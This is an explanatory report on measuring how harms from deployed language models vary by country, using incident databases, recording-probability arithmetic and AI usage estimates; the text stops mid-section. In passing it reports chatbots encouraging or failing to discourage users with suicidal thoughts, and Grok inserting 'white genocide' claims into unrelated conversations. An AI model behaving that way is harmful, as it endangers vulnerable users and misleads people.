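# Measuring geographic variation in harms from deployed language models

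## What a country's count of AI harms can show

Language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in response to requests. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Some uses cause harm. Scammers use them to draft messages, propagandists use them to draft posts, lawyers file court papers that cite cases the models invented, and some employers may come to need fewer staff. Researchers who study geographic variation try to find out whether these harms affect some countries more than others, and how to tell.

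A country's AI harms are hard to measure because nobody keeps a complete count of them. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), only the EU and California required companies to report AI incidents to the authorities as of May 2026, with New York to follow in 2027, and none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. Researchers therefore rely on public databases that draw mostly on news stories. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), where human editors vet reports that volunteers submit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

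South Africa is an example of how people interpret such records. In *South Africans’ street smarts blunt AI-enabled fraud*, the journalist Nicola Mawson (2026) counted 12 South African cases among the 1,618 AIID cases between March 2023 and April 2026, or less than 1%. Alistair Pugin, founder of the cloud technology firm Celyntis, told Mawson that the country's high crime rate had made its people harder to fool than people in richer places.

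South Africa's share of the database is close to its share of the world's population, so the figure isn't low. The country has 63.5 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, according to Statistics South Africa's *Population Growth in SA Remains Steady as Fertility Declines* (2026). That is 0.77% of the world's population, compared with 0.74% of the database. If the 1,618 cases were distributed in proportion to population, South Africa would have about twelve.

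The twelve records don't have much to do with gullibility either. In three of them, lawyers cited court cases that did not exist, one after relying on ChatGPT and another after relying on a product called Legal Genius. Being wary of strangers on the phone would not obviously prevent that. Pugin also suggested that limited internet access and low incomes protect South Africans for now. Unlike the claim about street smarts, this would mean that scammers reach fewer people, whether or not those people are easy to fool.

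### Exposure, harm rate and recording

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes up how widely people use AI systems, how often that use does harm, and how readily anyone reports it. As a formula:

N = E × h × p

N is the number of harms that a database or agency records for a country over some period. E is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, which might mean the number of users, conversations, or people an offender could target. The harm rate h is the number of harms per unit of exposure, such as per 100,000 users a year. The recording probability p is the chance that a harm that happened is recorded in the data.

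Pugin's remark about street smarts concerns h, and the remark about access concerns E. A low p would produce the same twelve records, so the count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

An invented example shows how badly a count can mislead.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Users (E) | 20 million | 5 million |
| Harms per 100,000 users a year (h) | 5 | 20 |
| Harms that happen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
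| Share of harms recorded (p) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Records (N) | 50 | 5 |
| Records per million users | 2.5 | 1 |

In a hypothetical case, country A has ten times as many recorded AI harms as country B, four times as many users, and a ten times higher probability that a harm is recorded. Dividing records by users makes A's harm rate look 2.5 times as high as B's, because it ignores the difference in recording. Correcting for both users and recording shows that a user in B is four times as likely to be harmed, since B's harm rate relative to A's is 0.1 / (0.25 × 0.1) = 4.

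Small differences between countries can compound into a tenfold difference in p. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record, and pass the record to someone who reports it; the database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If, for illustration, 80% of cases passed each filter in one country and 50% did in another, the database would record 26% of the first country's harms and 1.6% of the second's, a gap of nearly seventeen times.

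Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn researchers who use their data that an absence of records is not evidence that a country has had no incidents. They say nobody should present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of how coverage is skewed. They expect wealthy countries and English-language reporting to dominate the records. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, go a little further and treat incident data as reflecting reporting behaviour more than what occurred.

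Comparing a place with itself over time can get around an unknown p, because p drops out of the ratio if it stays roughly constant from one year to the next. Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million and 4 million of these, respectively. Harm therefore rose by two thirds while the harm rate fell from 60% of conversations to 33%. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two to twelve, which on its own would have suggested that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

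Those estimates are rough. They extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and when the researchers simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, only 59% of the simulations showed rising exposure and a falling harm rate. The logic is still sound within one country, but it fails between countries because p need not be the same in South Africa as in the United States.

### Incidents and hazards

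Before anyone can count, they have to settle what counts. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, as Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give it, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
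- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to an AI incident but did not. The AIID instead includes any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important causal role.

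The difference matters particularly for fraud. Atherton and McGregor describe a bank employee stopping a customer from transferring money to a scammer who has cloned someone's voice. The AIID counts this as an incident, but under the OECD's wording it looks more like a hazard, because no money was transferred. If a country's banks were good at stopping suspicious transfers, it would therefore record fewer incidents under the OECD's definition but just as many under the AIID's. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so including hazards increases the total by more than half.

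It is even harder to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure, or one model harming many people, counts as one incident or thousands. AIID editors may file a coordinated campaign as a single record, and may also give a separate record to one episode within it. Of the twelve AIID entries on self-harm in 2025, some described one person's death and others described the behaviour of chatbots across whole platforms. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that together they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The formula works only if N, h and p all refer to the same unit, and a database record is not a reliable unit of harm.

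### The meanings of "where"

Saying that a harm happened in a country can mean several things, and one of Mawson's twelve South African cases illustrates most of them. The targets were teenagers in Rockingham County, North Carolina. Fake local headlines and a student's likeness drew them to malicious websites, which served harmful advertising or malware after identifying a visitor as a student or local resident. Investigators linked nearly 100 of the sites to a central operation in South Africa.

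The scam belongs to South Africa if harms are counted by the offender's country, which is why it appears in Mawson's list, and to the United States if they are counted by the victims' country. It can't be counted by the developer's country, because Mawson doesn't name the tool, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess a developer from a system's style or market share. Language doesn't identify a single country either, since the bait was presumably in English, which millions of people in both countries speak. A count by the news outlet's location would put Mawson's article under Johannesburg and a North Carolina newspaper's story about the same scam under the United States.

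The choice changes the total for the whole list. Two of the twelve entries concern harm to people outside South Africa, and one incident appears twice. Counting only distinct incidents that harmed people in South Africa would give nine or ten, a drop of about a fifth even before considering street smarts.

An AI system's developer and its victims can be in different countries. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merges three public databases into 9,001 incidents and distinguishes the organisation that provides or deploys a system from the people or bodies it affects. In one of its examples, changes that the American company Google made to its search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

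The databases do little to distinguish these meanings. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found no field for the affected country in the AIID, and the current editors' guide still lists only four core fields: developer, deployer, harmed party and system. A supplementary classification scheme includes locations, but editors have never applied it to the full database. Mawson's team therefore had to infer nationality from the records, with help from an AI tool. The OECD's reporting framework includes an optional question about the country or countries where an incident occurred, but gives no rule for answering it. If an American voice were cloned in South Africa to rob a pensioner in Canada, the incident could be recorded under any or all of the three countries.

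A third database, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), has a country field, which Agarwal and Nene describe as covering an incident's "geographic origin and/or primary extent". The field can therefore record where an incident began, where it mainly occurred, or both. In May 2024 the United States had 424 of the repository's 905 entries, or 47%. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, had 21, or 2.3%. If these counts reflected how easily people are harmed, as the explanation that credited South Africans with street smarts assumes, Indians would be around seven times as hard to harm as the average person, which is implausible.

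A rate is meaningful only if E, h and p use the same definition of "where" as N. Mengesha and colleagues suggest ensuring this by writing out a question before collecting any data: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events happen in this period? "How much AI fraud is there in South Africa?" becomes something like "Among adults living in South Africa who receive a call in a cloned voice, how many lose money in a year?" This question locates the harm by where the victim lives and defines exposure as the number of people who receive the calls.

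Exposure in that sense depends little on how many South Africans use chatbots. More generally, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the reported harm in 499 incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) fell on people who had not used the system. A country with few users may still have many targets, so dividing fraud harms by its number of users would give a misleading rate even if every harm were recorded.

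### Text, voice and image

A strict count of harms from language models would include only cases in which a system generated or processed text, such as a chatbot's false answer, a phishing message or an invented legal citation. It would leave out cloned voices and generated pictures or video, including deepfakes, which are media made or altered by AI to show something that never happened. Mawson's list would shrink again. It would keep the fabricated citations and the May 2025 episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. It would lose the deepfake videos that used the former finance minister Trevor Manuel to sell fake investments, as well as the biometric checks that decide who can collect a welfare grant.

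The AIID's labels only partly allow this sorting. Its editors have separate labels for large language models, chatbots, voice cloning and synthetic images, audio and video. But they also have an umbrella label, synthetic media technology, for cases where the type is mixed or the source is unclear, and they do not have to add missing system labels to old records. News reports often don't name the tool. Many scams also combine several tools. For example, a language model may write the script that a cloned voice reads out, and the victim may know only about the voice.

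Combining language model incidents with other AI incidents matters because much of the harm doesn't come from text, and different kinds of output do different damage. Of the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues coded, 219 involved text, 93 images, 76 video, 49 audio and 62 more than one kind. False statements by the model were a common cause of the text incidents, while malicious use was the most common cause for every other type. In the AIID as a whole, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to MIT's *incident timeline*, a set of charts based on records classified by a language model. A count of all AI incidents, used as a stand-in for language model incidents, would therefore largely describe deepfakes.

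### Harms that leave a date

The most debated harms from language models differ in how likely they are to produce a record. Fraud produces the best records, since a payment has a date, an amount and a victim with a bank account in some country. But AI's role is missing from those records, because a person who loses money to a well-written message may never learn that a machine wrote it.

Misuse, meaning deliberate use for other crimes or for terrorism, can be dated when an attack happens, the police make an arrest or a company closes an account. Failed and abandoned attempts mostly leave no record. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they tried to apply their method to cyberattacks. Attackers do not declare their activity and nobody reports failed attacks, so the researchers could not classify the trend.

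A piece of misinformation usually has a posting date and sometimes a fact-check, but there is no such record of its effect on what people believe. For example, Mawson's list includes an apparently AI-generated picture that circulated before Thailand's February 2026 election and showed the prime minister at dinner with a South African businessman. Anyone can date the picture, but the record cannot show whether it changed any votes.

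Incident databases record little job loss. It builds up over months, often through vacancies that a firm never advertises, and Li and colleagues note that harms which accumulate without a single triggering event are unlikely to surface in these databases. Lawful redundancies also fit poorly with definitions of harm. They injure nobody's health and breach no right on the OECD's list, though they might count as harm to a community. AIID editors classify a study of a general pattern as an "issue" rather than an incident unless it identifies particular events. The effect is visible in the MIT data that *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses. Of 1,498 incidents, 567 fall under malicious actors, 196 under misinformation, and 24 (1.6%) under socioeconomic and environmental harms. Job loss can account for only some of those 24.

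For the other harms, a researcher who could estimate p might divide the recorded cases by it to get a plausible total. This helps little with job losses because almost none are recorded, and a country with zero recorded cases still has zero after dividing by any p. Evidence on job losses has to come from employment statistics, which show fairly well when and where jobs disappeared but not whether a language model contributed.

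## How news reports become incident records

Most entries in the AIID and the AIM began as news articles, so fraud, deepfakes and chatbot failures usually reach these databases only after somebody has written about them. A country's count therefore depends partly on what its journalists publish and who reads it. Job losses almost never appear in the databases. Published figures for each country's share of incidents cover all AI systems in the databases, not only language models.

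### Six filters

In 2025 a Facebook video, apparently made with AI, appeared to show the Albanian emergency doctor Skënder Brataj and the journalist Blendi Fevziu promoting a "miracle" cream. The case is number 1451 in the AIID, and Daniel Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, describes it in *AI Incident Roundup*, a review of the new records from February to April 2026. To be recorded, it had to pass all six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe.

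The scam could be detected only if a buyer noticed that the cream did nothing or someone noticed that Brataj had never recommended it. The scammers probably made this easier by choosing a well-known doctor, since he could deny the endorsement. The harm must then be attributed to AI. Odd lip movements may reveal that a video is fake, but a sales message that a language model wrote in fluent Albanian has no such sign, so this step probably filters out more harms from language models than from deepfakes.

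Somebody then has to make a lasting record of the event, since an advertisement, for example, can be deleted. The record also has to reach someone willing to report it, and Mengesha and colleagues note that governments suppress some terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. Someone at the database then has to find the report. The reports on Brataj's video were presumably in Albanian, so someone at the AIID had to look for reports in that language. Finally, the event has to fit the database's scope. If nobody bought the cream, the video would still be an incident for the AIID but perhaps only a hazard for the OECD.

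In the previous section's invented comparison, pass rates of 80% and 50% produced a seventeenfold gap, because each of the six filters widened it by a factor of 1.6. If the second country matched the first on one filter, the gap would still be more than tenfold. Database maintainers can capture more incidents by searching more thoroughly, but they have little control over whether anyone notices a harm or writes it down.

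That arithmetic treats every harm in a country as equally likely to pass each filter, which isn't realistic. Suppose that half of a country's harms are vivid and pass each filter 90% of the time, while the other half are quiet and pass 10% of the time. The average chance at each filter is still 50%, but the database would record 27% of the harms instead of the 1.6% in the earlier comparison, and nearly all the recorded harms would be vivid.

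Mengesha and colleagues give examples of harms that are likely and unlikely to be recorded. A shocking answer from a chatbot in the United States is very likely to be recorded if it goes viral. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is very unlikely to be, because the harm is spread thinly and no single victim can afford to pursue it. The recording probability p therefore varies within a country by type of harm. A country where most AI harms are celebrity deepfakes will look worse than one where most are unfair refusals of credit, even if both suffer the same amount of harm.

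### The AIID's volunteers and editors

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID through a web form, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the scope. Few people submit reports. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had sent the rest. Most contributors submit articles they come across. Some set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to look at sources in other languages.

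Even among the 123, the work is divided very unevenly. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, which used data from March 2025, a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports while most had submitted one, and the top submitters were current or former editors. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Atherton alone had submitted 149. The eight news sites that supplied the most reports were all British or American, with *The Guardian* first at 143.

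The list of outlets suggests which countries' news the contributors were reading, but it does not show where the harms happened, because an American newspaper can report on a harm in Kenya. The database's founder, Sean McGregor (2021), wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the data reflected the geographic biases of its submitters, who were mostly based in English-speaking countries. At that time the database took only English material. He added that much of the original data came from staff at member organisations of the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that then ran the database, and that this partly explained why Google and Facebook appeared so often.

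### The AIM's software

In the AIM, software does the work that volunteers and editors do for the AIID. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process has worked like this since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into a cluster, which it calls an event. The AIM retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags.
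2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among them.
4. Another model, o3-mini, reads three of the event's articles, each from a different outlet, and writes a title, a summary and other details, including the country where the event happened.
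5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD says about 1,000 AI events go through this process each day. It gives two figures for the number of incidents or hazards that result, around 10 a day and around 30 a day. The higher figure looks closer. The AIM held 14,530 entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted in spring 2026, and the OECD's website showed about 18,935 in November, an increase of more than 20 a day. The AIID added 148 between May and July 2026, or fewer than two a day, according to Atherton's next roundup.

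Duplication accounts for a large part of that difference. The AIM attaches new articles to an event for only four days after the event first appears, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. News about a serious harm often continues for years, through a lawsuit, a trial and a settlement. The fifth step above is supposed to merge these events, but it misses many. When Mengesha and colleagues used the AIM to study their question about chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matching American entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained. Of the twelve matching entries in the AIID, six were individual cases.

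Duplication could distort comparisons between countries as well as totals. An American lawsuit that newspapers follow for two years can become several entries, while a scam that one Ugandan newspaper mentions once can become at most one. If incidents in rich countries typically get more follow-up coverage, the AIM will overstate those countries' share of incidents even if it contains every incident.

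The country label can also be unreliable. In November 2026, the AIM's website listed an entry under Serbia about criminals who used AI-generated influencers on TikTok and Instagram to sell fake goods. The summary described a general pattern and named no Serbian victim. The story may have come from a Serbian outlet, in which case the label shows where it was published rather than where the harm occurred.

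Before November 2024, the AIM used an older classifier, which the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes. On test sentences, it found 90% of those that described AI incidents, and 89% of the sentences it flagged did describe one. These figures measure part of the capture filter, because they concern sentences in articles already collected by Event Registry, which the OECD then described as processing 150,000 English articles a day. They don't measure how many harms went unreported by English-language outlets. The OECD has been reprocessing the older entries with the newer method.

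### Geographic shares

The AIAAIC repository, the third main database, is closer in method to the AIID. Anyone can submit an entry, and reviewers check it before publication. Its scope is wider, covering controversies as well as incidents, and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes its emphasis on broader effects such as job displacement, environmental damage and misleading marketing. The repository doesn't publish its contributors' names, so outsiders can't check how much of the work a few people do.

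| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what adds entries | Volunteers and editors | Software that sorts news | Volunteers and reviewers |
| Size | 1,618 (July 2026) | About 18,935 with hazards (November 2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
| Country of the harm | No field | Language model assigns it | One field for origin, main extent or both |
| Published share | African countries about 4.2% (February 2020 to July 2026) | African countries about 1.3% (February 2020 to July 2026) | US, UK and China about 60% (May 2024) |

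The AIAAIC figure comes from Agarwal and Nene, who found that the United States had 47% of the entries, the United Kingdom 6.5% and China 5.9%. Another 2.9% carried the label "USA; Global", so about half of the entries listed the United States.

Some incident records don't involve language models, chatbots or deepfakes. The automotive sector was the second largest in the AIAAIC repository, with 9.5% of entries, and in the AIID the car maker Tesla and the robotaxi company Cruise were the deployers in 51 of 657 incidents. A country where many people drive semi-automated cars will have more entries for that reason alone.

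The African shares come from Marie Iradukunda's 2026 post on the AIID's blog, *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's population. Its share of the AIID is less than a quarter of that percentage, and its share of the AIM is about a fourteenth.

Coverage within Africa is also uneven. If 4.2% of the AIID's 1,618 records are African, there are about 68 African records. South Africa's twelve would be more than a sixth of that total, although only about one in 24 Africans lives there.

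### Why the AIM and AIID shares differ threefold

Both databases draw on news, and Mengesha and colleagues think the databases' sources overlap substantially. It is therefore odd that the African share is three times as high in one as in the other.

The AIM does not seem to hold fewer African entries than the AIID. If Iradukunda's 1.3% applied to the AIM's total in spring 2026, the AIM would have about 120 African incidents, or about 190 African entries with hazards included, which is two or three times as many as the AIID. But the AIM had six to ten times as many entries overall, so its low African share may be due more to the number of entries it collects from other continents than to what it misses in Africa.

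Duplicates could explain most of this difference. If the AIM held three entries for each distinct incident outside Africa and one for each incident in Africa, removing the duplicates would raise the African share from 1.3% to 3.8%, close to the AIID's 4.2%. Three to one is not an extreme assumption, given that the American self-harm search returned 77 entries for three cases, although many of those entries were general stories, and self-harm lawsuits get unusually heavy coverage.

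The choice of sources probably matters as well. The OECD says the AIM uses "reputable international news outlets", whereas Iradukunda says the AIID scans African news sources and fact-checking services. Most African incidents in the databases involve deepfakes, scams and fraud, which fact-checkers write about. An African fact-checker's note on a fake investment video could easily enter the AIID without appearing in an international newspaper.

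Many of these videos have no known victims, so the AIM might class them as hazards while the AIID counts them as incidents. Iradukunda refers to the AIM's "AI incidents" but does not say whether the figure includes hazards. If it excludes them, some of the gap comes from the difference in definitions.

The AIID has no country field, so someone also had to decide which records were African, and the rule they used could change Africa's share. One 2026 record, for example, concerns smart glasses from the American company Meta, which reportedly exposed intimate footage of their users to human reviewers in Kenya. The reviewers were in Africa, but the people in the footage may not have been. With only about 68 African records, counting a dozen such cases differently would move Africa's share of the AIID by most of a percentage point.

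Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other, but a researcher could easily do so by looking up each of the AIID's African incidents in the AIM. If most of them were there, duplicates elsewhere would be the main cause of the gap. If most were missing, the cause would be the AIM's sources or its classifier.

### Search effort

The Albanian cream video entered the AIID because Atherton searched for incidents that the database had missed. In early 2026 he ran concentrated searches of news outlets and fact-checking services in the Balkans and elsewhere in Southeastern Europe. His roundup covers 109 new records, including one from Albania, one from Kosovo, four from Croatia and at least four from Bulgaria. These four countries have about 15 million people, or 0.2% of the world's population, but account for at least 9% of the new records.

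Most of the harms weren't new. The Croatian videos, which misused the likenesses of the footballer Luka Modrić and other public figures, dated from 2023 and 2024. Three of the Bulgarian records concerned 2024 advertisements for medical or joint-pain products. The fourth described a network of apparently fake Facebook profiles, with AI-generated faces, that had promoted a political party's posts before an election. The fraud had been there for up to three years, but editors added the records in the spring of 2026 because somebody was then searching the local press. A chart of records by the date they were added would therefore misleadingly show a wave of AI fraud reaching the Balkans that spring.

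Atherton points out that scammers often reuse the same template across borders with a face that local people trust. A fake cardiologist sold a hypertension product in Kosovo, much as fake experts sold health products in Croatia and Bulgaria. Similar videos have very likely circulated in neighbouring countries too, but an English-language newspaper is unlikely to cover a video with a local doctor's face, so finding it takes someone who reads the local language.

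Search effort changes p in the formula but not E or h. It can also change p quickly, as when Croatia's p rose sharply in one quarter, which weakens the argument that p drops out when a researcher compares a country with itself over time. Editors could partly remedy this by logging which sources they searched, in which languages and for how long. Researchers could then compare the number of incidents per hour of searching, as ecologists do when they count animals. Without such a log, a zero for a country could mean that an editor searched for a week and found nothing or that nobody searched.

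Researchers who use the databases also have trouble finding relevant incidents. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) looked for incidents involving workers in both the AIM and the AIID. The AIM had a "workers" label, and a search for the United States between January 2023 and August 2024 returned 600 incidents. The AIID had no such label, so Ledford searched all 721 of its incidents by keyword, found 127 that mentioned terms such as "hiring" or "workplace", and judged 57 of them to be about the effects of AI on labour. The keyword "scheduling" returned only six incidents, all relevant, while only a third of those returned by "compensation" were relevant.

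The AIM figure for one country was ten times the AIID figure for the whole world. The AIM's label is broad, covering even people who build AI systems under pressure at work, and 35% of the 600 were classed as future threats, whereas Ledford had excluded speculative harms from the AIID set. Two careful researchers could therefore publish very different figures for AI's harm to workers by choosing different databases. Their figures for a country could differ in the same way if they had to identify it by keyword.

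### What newspapers in different countries cover

The amount of AI news varies widely between countries. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 42,853 articles whose text they could download, 18,399 came from outlets in the United States, 936 from Nigeria, 484 from South Africa, 235 from Kenya and 38 from Uganda.

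The four African countries together supplied 4.0% of the articles in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, close to Africa's 4.2% of the AIID. American outlets supplied 42.9%, close to the American share of the AIAAIC repository. We would expect this if incident counts mostly followed the volume of English-language AI news. India doesn't fit this pattern, with 11.6% of the articles but only 2.3% of the AIAAIC entries. Indian newspapers publish plenty about AI, so either many of the incidents they report never enter the repository, or much of their coverage concerns events abroad. The sample also excludes paywalled articles and everything in French, Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, so the African match may be partly coincidence.

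Newspapers also differ in which harms they write about. The same three researchers examined this for six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used GPT-4o to pick out 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort the effects into seven categories. The table covers four of these categories and shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each one. An article could mention several.

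| | South Africa | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 44.6 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 |
| Malicious use | 32.5 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 |
| Misinformation | 18.9 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 |

The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security, but they weren't huge. South African outlets were 1.8 times as likely as Israeli ones to mention socioeconomic or environmental harm, and the widest gap for malicious use was about 1.2 times. The United States had 38 times as many articles in the 27-country sample as South Africa did, so the volume of coverage probably distorts incident counts far more than the choice of subject does. Still, a factor of 1.8 would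 affect comparisons between countries for a single kind of harm, and it is larger than the 1.6 per filter that produced a seventeenfold gap in the invented example.

National averages also hide differences between outlets in the same country. In the United States, 40.2% of articles from centre-right outlets mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm, compared with 25.7% from right-wing outlets. That gap is almost as wide as the one between South Africa and India. A country's profile therefore depends on which of its newspapers the researchers could download.

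The study covers risks that newspapers discuss, including predicted ones, whereas the databases record events. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common subject in South African and American articles, but it made up 1.6% of incidents in the MIT data described in the previous section. Newspapers mostly write about this harm as a trend or a forecast, and a story without a particular event is unlikely to pass the scope filter. South African newspapers' coverage of jobs and inequality would therefore do little to increase the country's incident count.

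One way to allow for differences in volume is to divide the number of incidents by the number of AI news events. The AIM's website can display its totals this way, and an OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, tracks 14 themes, such as synthetic media and child safety, over time by their share of coverage. Doing the same for each country would remove some of the effect of a large press, but the result would be the share of a country's AI news that concerns harm, which is a poor measure of how often people are harmed. A country whose newspapers mostly reprint technology companies' announcements would look safe even if harm there were common.

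### Whether the databases are at fault

Iradukunda argues that Africa's low share reflects a structural gap and "is not a failure of the databases". The databases can only include what somebody has made public, and few organisations in Africa monitor AI harms. She thinks this also explains why deepfakes, scams and fraud dominate the African records, since they circulate in public and a biased decision inside a government office does not. Her argument fits the six filters well, because most of them operate before a database is involved.

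A shortage of published reports doesn't explain the whole gap. If it did, the AIM and the AIID should show about the same African share, because both face that shortage. The threefold difference between them must come from how they collect and count. The Balkan searches also suggest that collection matters, since the reports already existed and one editor was able to add them in one quarter. Nobody has published how many African reports a similar search would find, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is structural. Iradukunda's post appeared on the AIID's own blog, and she thanks two of the people who run the database for their comments. That doesn't make her wrong, but an independent defence of the databases would carry more weight.

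Her proposals mostly target the early filters. She wants African governments to set up national monitoring, and funders to support the local journalists, researchers and civil society groups best placed to notice harms. She also asks local people to submit cases to the AIID. The OECD is developing an open submission process for the AIM and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Court rulings would improve the record of some harms, such as invented legal citations, but mostly for countries whose courts publish judgments online, which could widen the gap in coverage between those countries and others.

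More reports would help only if researchers recorded where the harms happened, which they often don't. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues assembled 1,331 incidents involving children from all three databases. Two team members read and labelled the incidents by hand but did not record the country, although this information was often available. For example, two of the cases the paper describes in detail took place in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, and at a school near Baltimore, where a detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Recording the country would have taken little work, but 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents came from the AIM, so each country's share would largely have reflected the AIM's sources and duplicates.

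## How much language models are used in each country

A country might have few recorded AI harms only because few people there use AI. Researchers can check this by dividing the number of records (N) by a measure of use (E). Since N = E × h × p, this leaves h × p, the rate at which use leads to a recorded harm.

E. Mengesha and colleagues point out that for most types of AI harm, data on use either don't exist or aren't public. The available estimates can differ widely. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares two figures for Kenya. In a survey for the marketing agency We Are Social, 97.5% of Kenyan adults online said they had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world. Microsoft's estimate for Kenya was 8.7%.

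Microsoft's figure covers everyone aged 15 to 64, including people who are offline, while the 97.5% covers only online adults. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that imply about 36% of Kenya's people are online, so 97.5% of online adults would be about 35% of all adults. Using the same denominator reduces the gap from elevenfold to fourfold. The remaining gap must come from differences in what each source counts as using AI, who answered the survey, and errors in Microsoft's estimate.

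### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft's figures cover 147 economies, which makes them the obvious choice for comparing rich and poor countries. They estimate the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in a given period. Misra and colleagues, who work at the company, describe how they build the estimate from the diagnostic data that many Windows computers send back:

1. They work out what share of a country's Windows users visited any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They ignore people with less than 90 minutes of tracked activity of any kind in a month.
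2. If unusually few people in the country share their data, they blend its figure with the global average. A country with half the average sharing rate gets half its figure from the global average.
3. They multiply the result by a score for how many PCs and tablets the country has per working-age person.
4. They estimate the number of phone users from the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, then subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both.

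Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports a world average rate of AI use of 17.8%. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 70.1%, and Cambodia the lowest, at 5.7%, a twelvefold difference. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%. In the second quarter, the world average rose to 18.8% and the Emirates' rate to 73.3%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

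Microsoft says the gap in usage between the Global North (roughly, the rich industrial countries) and the Global South is widening. It grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, when the averages were 28.8% and 16.2%. The ratio between the averages hardly changed, rising from 1.75 to 1.78. The ratio matters for comparing harm rates, because doubling the number a rate is divided by halves the rate.

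I would be wary of the figures for the poorest countries.

The step 3 score has a minimum of 0.1, so the country with the fewest computers per person gets 0.1 whatever its true ratio. Misra and colleagues set this minimum to avoid unrealistically low estimates, but halving it would roughly halve the estimate for that country. Step 4 assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split their web browsing, which the researchers say is difficult to validate.

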